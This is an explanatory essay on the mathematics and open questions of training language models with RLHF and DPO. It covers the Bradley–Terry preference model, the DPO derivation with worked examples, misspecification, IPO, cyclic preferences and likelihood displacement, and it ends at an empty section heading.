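# What is still not understood about training language models with RLHF and DPO

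## How RLHF and DPO learn from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model on judgments of which of two responses is better. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. Preference training then shifts the model towards the responses that people, or another model standing in for them, prefer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) credits RLHF with a part in shaping ChatGPT and Claude. DPO dates from 2023 and has become a standard alternative for models with public weights, according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

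The mathematics of both methods is short, and hardly anyone disputes it. But practitioners cannot predict which settings, data and starting model will make a particular run succeed.

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Because these products are tiny, researchers work with their logarithms. A response with log-probability −40 is about seven times as likely as one with log-probability −42.

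### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a Reddit post by a young man who is cycling to the beach the next day on his first ever date, feels nervous and wants tips. One model's summary says he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. Another model's summary mentions the beach, but also that it is his first date, that they are cycling and that he is nervous. If a labeller picks the second summary, the result is a preference pair with the post as the prompt, the second summary as the chosen response and the first as the rejected one. The researchers released 64,832 such comparisons.

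As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calling an answer "chosen" means only that it was preferred to the alternative shown with it, and both may be wrong.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips. They used comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. In one experiment, they removed human inconsistency by replacing the human judges with a program that knew the true reward. Predicting comparisons still worked much better than predicting scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

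Later work mostly agrees. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one study that argues for ratings over comparisons. They also identify a setting, where the order of the very best items matters most, in which a mixture of the two beats either alone on the same budget. Lambert also notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, so comparisons can teach a model things that its labellers could not easily demonstrate.

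### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages of RLHF that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, SFT, the contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting SFT model became the starting point for the policy. Another copy was frozen as the reference model, which training uses to measure how far the policy has moved.

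The second stage produces a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. For some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses each; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The team took the SFT model, removed its last layer and had it output a single number instead. To get from pairwise choices to scores they needed an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

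$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first response, and r is the score. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of who will win. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the labellers' actual choices are as probable as possible, so training minimises

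$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the dataset, where y_w is the chosen response (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser). Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing here. Ouyang and colleagues used that freedom to set the average score of their contractors' own demonstrations to zero.

The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 70%. This is close to how well one labeller could predict another's choices, but the rate of agreement also means that a good deal of the training signal reflects disagreement among labellers.

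The Bradley–Terry model is more doubtful. It infers the strength of a preference from how often people express it, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that frequency and strength can differ. Labellers may nearly always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly always prefer one without dangerous medical advice, even though the second preference is stronger. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay for the better answer in over 25,000 pairs. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the model implies. Scores learned from the payments also predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than scores learned from plain choices, although this test somewhat favours the method trained on payments.

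In the third stage the policy learns to write responses that score well, under a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy puts 90% on one of them, the divergence is 0.37. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

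A reward model is reliable only on data similar to what it was trained on, and a policy optimised hard against it will exploit its errors. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, even though a program with access to the true score made the comparisons. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. For language models, Stiennon and colleagues use the KL term both to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

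The optimisation is usually done with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Because text consists of discrete tokens, gradients cannot flow directly from the reward back to the policy's parameters, so the algorithm has to learn by trial. The policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it once, at the end, while the KL penalty applies to each token (as described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the rest, clipping each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and Liu and colleagues count the memory and computation it requires among PPO's drawbacks. A run therefore involves four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic.

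RLHF is complicated, but it worked well for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. It solves the third-stage objective analytically and uses the solution to turn the second-stage loss into a loss that trains the policy directly.

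Start with the objective for one prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation for a moment. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so it can join the reward inside a single average. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), everything fits into one log ratio:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

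This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator, added up over all responses, does not come to 1, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), fixes that and leaves behind a term, −log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. With the prompt written back in, the best policy is therefore

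$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives them 73% and 27%. With β = 0.1, it gives the first response 99.995%.

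The formula was already known in 2023, and by itself it is not much use, because Z(x) sums over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the small example, with β = 1, the log ratio is 0.38 for the first response and −0.62 for the second. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, to each gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

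Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The sum nobody could compute has dropped out. What remains is a probability of preference that depends only on the policy and the reference model, and fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

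$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here θ denotes the policy's trainable parameters, and ρ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. DPO in effect scores a response by β log ρ, which is called the implicit reward. The margin is log ρ for the chosen response minus log ρ for the rejected one, without the factor β.

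Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can express everything an ordinary reward model can, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Each set of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one in DPO's form. However, the equivalence with RLHF depends on assumptions about the labellers, the data and the optimiser that real training runs may not satisfy.

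The gradient, which determines each training step, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with r̂ for the implicit reward. The second bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, large when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round and small once the ranking is comfortably right. It seems to matter. When the team trained a summariser simply to raise one probability and lower the other, without the weight, it produced strings of the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

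### A worked example

Consider an example pair with β = 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, and both give the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. Both log ratios are zero, so the margin is zero, the predicted chance that the chosen response is preferred is 50%, and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

After some training the policy gives the chosen response −38 and the rejected one −45. The reference model has not changed.

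| | Reference | Policy | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −42 | −45 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying it by β gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.622, so the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. The weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378.

The chosen response is now about seven times as probable as before and the rejected one a twentieth as probable, yet the implicit reward still gives the correct preference a probability of only 62%. Reaching 90% at this β would require a margin of about 22. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it would also be 0.474 if both responses had become less likely, provided the rejected one had fallen enough further to give the same margin.

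The average loss over many pairs can also fall while the loss on some of them rises. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and although the overall loss went down, 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

### What the 2023 paper tested

The original DPO experiments covered three tasks and models of up to 6 billion parameters. For sentiment, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large continue the openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. This let them plot the reward each method achieved against its KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 runs, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the true reward directly. A faulty reward model cannot explain DPO's lead over that version, so PPO's optimisation must have fallen short, and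 better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The DPO paper tested summarisation with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, trained on the Reddit comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. DPO's win rate (the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's response) was about 61%, and PPO's was 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO 47% of the time when asked which summary was better, and 54% when also asked to consider conciseness. The paper used the second wording for its main results because it came closer to the human judgments. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had trained on, with a win rate of 36% against PPO's 26%.

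The dialogue task lacked a useful PPO baseline. The team tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia-2.8B. They instead compared DPO with a compute-intensive substitute that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO matched or outperformed this substitute.

The DPO paper showed that a much simpler method could compete with the paper's own implementation of PPO. The experiments used small models, and a language model judged most of the results.

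### What the derivation leaves open

DPO usually trains offline, on a fixed set of responses, whereas PPO trains online, on responses sampled from the current policy. Both methods require people to choose the settings, the data and the reference model, and the derivation gives little guidance on these choices.

The settings include β, the learning rate (which scales each update) and the number of passes through the data. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of one millionth by default, but β = 0.5 for summarisation, and report that they did not meaningfully tune β. The derivation starts from existing pairs of responses and does not specify who should write them, who should judge them or how different the two responses in a pair should be.

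Choosing a reference model can be harder than it looks. In the method's outline, the reference model generates the responses, but the original experiments could not follow that outline. The Reddit comparisons came from a different SFT model, and no SFT model was available for dialogue, so the team made a reference model by fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen responses.

DPO was published in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that people didn't find data and settings that made it work until about that autumn, and that models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then set off a wave of research.

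That history illustrates the difference between showing that a method works and explaining why. A win rate of 61% against 57% shows that one trained model did better than another on a particular task. An explanation would let someone predict the effect of doubling β or of using another model's responses in the data. InstructGPT's first stage is a small example of a method that worked without such an explanation. Judged by loss on held-out examples, the usual measure, the SFT models were overfitting after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes because this improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. That was a sound decision for their model and data, but another team could infer almost nothing from it about how many passes to make.

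## What mathematical analysis proves about the two methods

The derivation of DPO solves the RLHF objective for the best policy and assumes that the trained model can match it. This assumption holds if the model can represent every possible distribution over responses. Theorists call such a policy tabular, because a lookup table with a separate adjustable entry for each response to each prompt could represent them all. A language model is not tabular, because its billions of parameters are far fewer than the possible responses, and each parameter affects the probabilities of many responses. Training that raises the probability of one response therefore also changes the probabilities of others, sometimes in a direction that the preference data contradicts.

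### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. For a fixed β and reference model, each setting of the network's parameters implies a reward for every response. All the rewards the network can express in this way form a surface inside the much larger space of possible reward functions. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it and arrives at the same policy as RLHF. If it lies elsewhere, statisticians call the model misspecified, and DPO settles on the point of the surface that minimises

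$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

Here n is the number of times a pair appears in the data, p* is the true probability that labellers prefer the first response, and p_θ is the probability implied by the policy. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the surface, at a point that depends on the pair counts. The counts don't affect a tabular policy, which can bring every term to zero, but a restricted policy has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and pairs that appear more often get more weight.

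### A worked case of preference reversal

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The policy starts at the reference model, θ = 0, where each response has probability one third and the mean reward is 1.

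Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, lowering it does the opposite, and C always stays between them. The policy therefore cannot produce the correct order, which is B, then A, then C. A negative θ is the best available choice because it at least ranks B first.

The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy's implicit rewards, leaving out a constant that cancels, are βθ for A, −βθ for B and 0 for C.

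| Comparison | True preference | Policy's prediction | Sign of θ it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 73% | σ(βθ) | Positive |
| B over C | 88% | σ(−βθ) | Negative |
| B over A | 73% | σ(−2βθ) | Negative |

Suppose the dataset contains 50 comparisons of A with C and only 5 of each other pair. The DPO loss is lowest where the pulls in the two directions balance:

$$50\,\big(0.731-\sigma(\beta\theta)\big) = 5\,\big(0.881-\sigma(-\beta\theta)\big) + 10\,\big(0.731-\sigma(-2\beta\theta)\big)$$

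At βθ = 0.40, both sides equal about 6.6. With β = 1, which matches the published figures, the policy ends at θ = 0.40 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. B, the best response, is now the least likely, and the mean reward has dropped from 1 to 0.895. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO instead ends at θ = −0.43, with probabilities of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31 and a mean reward of 1.17.

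The good and bad results differ only in which pairs are compared. In both cases the labels are clean and the reference model gives every response substantial probability. The calculation assumes perfect optimisation and uses the exact preference probabilities, as if the data were unlimited but the proportions of the pairs were fixed. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not end below the starting reward, because staying at the reference model is always an option and incurs no KL penalty. The reversal also goes further than likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability but the rejected one usually loses more.

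Beyond this example, the analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy so close to the reference model that the curved surface of expressible rewards is nearly flat. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a large enough β makes the error from treating the surface as flat arbitrarily small. The example does not need this assumption because its implicit rewards are exactly linear in θ. With the lopsided counts, βθ is 0.40 for any β, and any positive θ puts the mean reward below 1.

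### AuxDPO

The same paper proposes a repair called AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each training response in the loss. Without restrictions, these offsets could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution, at least near the reference model.

In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B is such a change, because it does not push θ in either direction. With β = 1, AuxDPO can set θ to −0.5 and give A and B an offset of 1.5 each. Their total rewards are then −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and C stays at 0. All three preferences fit perfectly, so the counts no longer matter, and the mean reward is 1.20 in both datasets. Under the lopsided counts, IPO (explained below) and DPOP, a variant that penalises a loss of probability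 on chosen responses, reverse the order less severely than DPO does. Each ends with a mean reward of 0.969.

This example also shows the error that comes from assuming a large β. At β = 1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective for this policy has θ close to −1.0 and a mean reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO moves in the right direction but covers only half the distance to that solution. The gap closes as β grows.

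Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of the questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, up from 25.4% before training. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when training could change only the last layer or a small adapter, as expected if it corrects for a restricted policy. But an offset for every response may also make training less sensitive to mislabelled or unusual pairs, so the benchmark gains don't show that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the graphics processors, compared with 29 GiB or less on each for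 DPO.

### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

RLHF also relies on a restricted model, since its reward model may be unable to express the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It scores each final policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
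|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better | Either can win |

In the bottom right cell, the two methods perform equally well if the policy and the reward model can express exactly the same rewards. Shi and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Swamy and colleagues.

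One small example proves both strict gaps. Two responses are equally good and a third is worse, but the model's features place the third exactly halfway between the other two. Suppose first that these features restrict the policy. Raising one good response above the bad one then pushes the other good response below it by the same amount on the log scale. The comparisons with the bad response cancel, so DPO stays at the reference model regardless of the size of the reward or β. Given the true reward and a small enough β, RLHF improves on the reference model by moving most of the probability onto one of the good responses. Sampling new pairs from the current policy does not solve this problem for DPO, even with a sampler designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

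Now suppose the same features restrict the reward model but not the policy. The same cancellation occurs when the reward model is trained, so it learns to give all three responses equal scores. RLHF then has no difference in reward to optimise and returns the reference model, while DPO finds the best policy.

Shi and colleagues argue that, for language models, the policy is typically harder to learn than the reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas the ideal policy has to adjust the probability of each token according to the rewards of everything the reference model might write after it. The policy therefore has to account for the reference model's behaviour as well as the reward. This may be why a small reward model can be enough to train a much larger policy, as when OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

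By the same argument, reward learning should need less data than DPO. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses described by d features, only k of which affect the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n. DPO's error cannot shrink faster than d/n, because mixing in the reference model makes every feature relevant. If 10 of 1,000 features affect the reward, k log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d.

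The proved gap between the two methods depends on an estimator that limits the number of features it may use. This estimator achieves the faster rate, but it is computationally demanding, and developers do not usually train reward models this way. Shi and colleagues also analyse an estimator that needs less computation, but its guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of k log d / n. The lower bound for DPO holds when n is at least of the order of d², and in that range the second estimator's guarantee is no better than d/n.

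Their experiments do show a gap between the two methods under ordinary training. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) as a reward model and another with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset. With less data, the reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward did, for both general quality and safety.

To test the dichotomy, the team compared RLHF with online DPO, using an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the restricted policy and the true reward, and DPO did better with a full policy and a restricted reward model. With both restricted, RLHF did worse than DPO, probably because the reward model was too weak. These results agree with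 the theory, but they come from one small model with three random seeds, and freezing layers only crudely imitates the limits of a network whose layers are all trained.

In the sentiment experiment in the original DPO paper, DPO beat even the version of PPO that received the true reward. A weak reward model cannot explain that lead, although Shi and colleagues also cite the experiment as a case of DPO beating PPO for that reason. Their theorem rules out such a lead when both methods optimise perfectly.

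### Near-certain preferences and the case for IPO

Even a tabular policy can run into trouble if preferences are close to certain. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show this by rewriting the shared objective of RLHF and DPO in terms of preference probabilities. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, both methods maximise

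$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where y comes from the policy and y′ from whatever produced the data. The function Ψ gives the log-odds, which grow without limit as q approaches 1. Moving from a 99% preference to 99.9% counts for as much as moving from 50% to 91%.

If one response always beats another, the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero. The KL penalty does not prevent this at any value of β.

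Few real preferences are that certain, but small samples make them look certain. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. When all the labels agree, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is.

In theory, a reward model has the same infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice its rewards stay well below that target, partly because developers regularise the model, and that this underfitting protects RLHF. Because the rewards are finite, the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

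Their own method, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces Ψ(q) with q itself, which can never exceed 1. In the form given by the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)-\tfrac12\right)^2\right]$$

with ρ as in the DPO loss. For β = 0.1 this loss is lowest at a margin of 5, which happens to be the margin in the worked example of the previous section. IPO would pull a larger margin back towards 5, while DPO would go on increasing it.

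The experiments in the IPO paper use bandit problems with a handful of possible responses and no language model. They support the argument about infinite targets but don't measure how much harm such targets do in normal training, which ends after a few passes through the data. IPO also doesn't fix the problems caused by a restricted policy, as its reversal in the three-response example shows.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy makes the preferred response the more probable one in every pair. The best RLHF policy does not always do this. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response is 10 lower than for the other response. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the best RLHF policy reduces this difference by only 5, so the other response remains about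 150 times as likely.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO then pursues a different goal from RLHF, but this seems to follow only if each pair is counted solely with its better response as the preferred one. If the labels sometimes favor the worse response, as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy as RLHF's, with the same 5 points left over. The example shows that a poor reference model can hold back both methods. Yang and colleagues' repair, constrained preference optimization, changes the target policy by adding a requirement to the RLHF objective that the policy rank the preferred response above the other.

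### Preferences that no score can describe

The results so far assume that some true reward exists and that labellers follow it. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, each response has a score, and the log-odds of preferring one response over another equal the difference between their scores. For any three responses, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first must therefore sum to zero. Conversely, if this sum is zero for every three responses, suitable scores exist.

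People can fail this test without contradicting themselves. Suppose they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of about 1, so the model requires log-odds of about 2 for A over C, or 88%. If the real figure is also 73%, the order is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. With equal numbers of each pair, the best fit predicts about 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C.

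Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose there are three equally large groups of labellers. The first ranks the responses A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the pool then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives every response the same score, and a tabular policy trained with DPO stays at the reference model.

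A larger network doesn't help with either problem. Wills and colleagues prove that the loss in excess of the best possible is at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from the limits of the network and shrinks as the network grows, while the second comes from the triangles and does not shrink. Under further conditions, they also prove a minimum loss proportional to the triangle term. The misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues study belongs to the first term. The triangle term also applies to an ordinary reward model in RLHF, which too predicts preferences from differences between scores.

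Pooling labellers' choices also loses information. An even split between two responses could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps disagree strongly. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), Qin and colleagues have shown that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify hidden types of labeller, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

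Standard datasets make it hard to measure how serious these problems are. Estimating the sum around a triangle requires several labels for each of its three pairs, but many datasets have only one. The InstructGPT team collected rankings, but one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the format would have hidden any inconsistency in that person's preferences.

The fixes for these problems drop different parts of the preference model. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the score but drops the assumption that the logistic curve σ turns score differences into probabilities. Its methods learn the curve from the data along with the policy. They still assume that the policy class contains the best policy, and the experiments, on synthetic data and a Qwen3 model, are proofs of concept.

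Nash learning drops the score. It looks for a policy whose responses no other policy can beat more than half the time, which in the cycle above means choosing each response a third of the time. The survey of preference tuning notes that IPO trained on fresh samples is equivalent to one such method. Nash learning gives a sensible answer for cyclic preferences, but it settles disagreements by how often people prefer one response to another, regardless of how strongly.

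### From three responses to a large model

The counterexamples prove that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent for every policy, even with clean labels, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They do not show how often the equivalence fails, and because they involve only three responses, applying them to a model with billions of parameters requires further argument.

Gopalan and colleagues' general results hold when β is above some threshold. The threshold depends on how sharply the network's log-probabilities curve as its parameters change, and the proof does not give the threshold's value for any real model. The original DPO experiments used β = 0.1 by default. In the three-response example, the local theory was already off by a factor of two at β = 1.

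In the theorem, n is the number of times the same two responses are compared, but most pairs in a typical preference dataset appear only once. A large network may be able to fit nearly all of them. The theorem would apply to such a dataset only if n counted comparisons of the same kind, where a kind is a group of comparisons that depend on the same parameters, such as a polite answer against a curt one. That is a reasonable reading, but the theorem does not define the kinds or provide a way to find them.

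The theory makes predictions that experiments could test. Changing the mix of pairs while keeping every label correct should sometimes change which responses a DPO model prefers, and the effect should weaken as more of the network becomes trainable. The dichotomy is harder to apply, because a team choosing between the two methods would need to know whether its policy or its reward model is further from what it has to represent. Shi and colleagues knew this because they had themselves frozen the layers, but a team training a full model cannot infer it from the number of parameters.

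## Why DPO can make preferred answers less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely. In the worked example, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 3. If they had fallen by 3 and 8 instead, the margin and the loss would have been the same, but the chosen response would have become less likely.

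| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −3 | −8 | 5 | 0.474 |

In the second case, the chosen response is a twentieth as likely as before, but the loss and the weight in the gradient are the same as in the first. This drop in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement. Researchers have reported it since 2024, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical problem with DPO.

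When the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. The change for any single response is tiny, since a log-probability of −40 is a chance of about 4 in a billion billion. Displacement matters because the probabilities of similar responses tend to rise or fall together, so whole kinds of answer can become more or less common.

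### How one update can lower both responses

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a small DPO step on one pair changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

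where C is a positive number that includes the learning rate and β. The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, as they tend to when the responses share many tokens. The chosen response falls if the inner product exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. With squared lengths of 4 and 15 and an inner product of 7, the changes are −3C and −8C. With 4, 5 and 2, they are +2C and −3C.

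Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient, which tends to make both responses less likely. Training can also make both more likely, which is a problem if its purpose is to stop the model from giving the rejected answer.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the inner product was positive for 71% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs with a Llama 3 8B model. A positive inner product slows the rise in the chosen response's probability, but the probability falls only if the inner product exceeds the squared length of g_w.

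### From "No" to "Yes"

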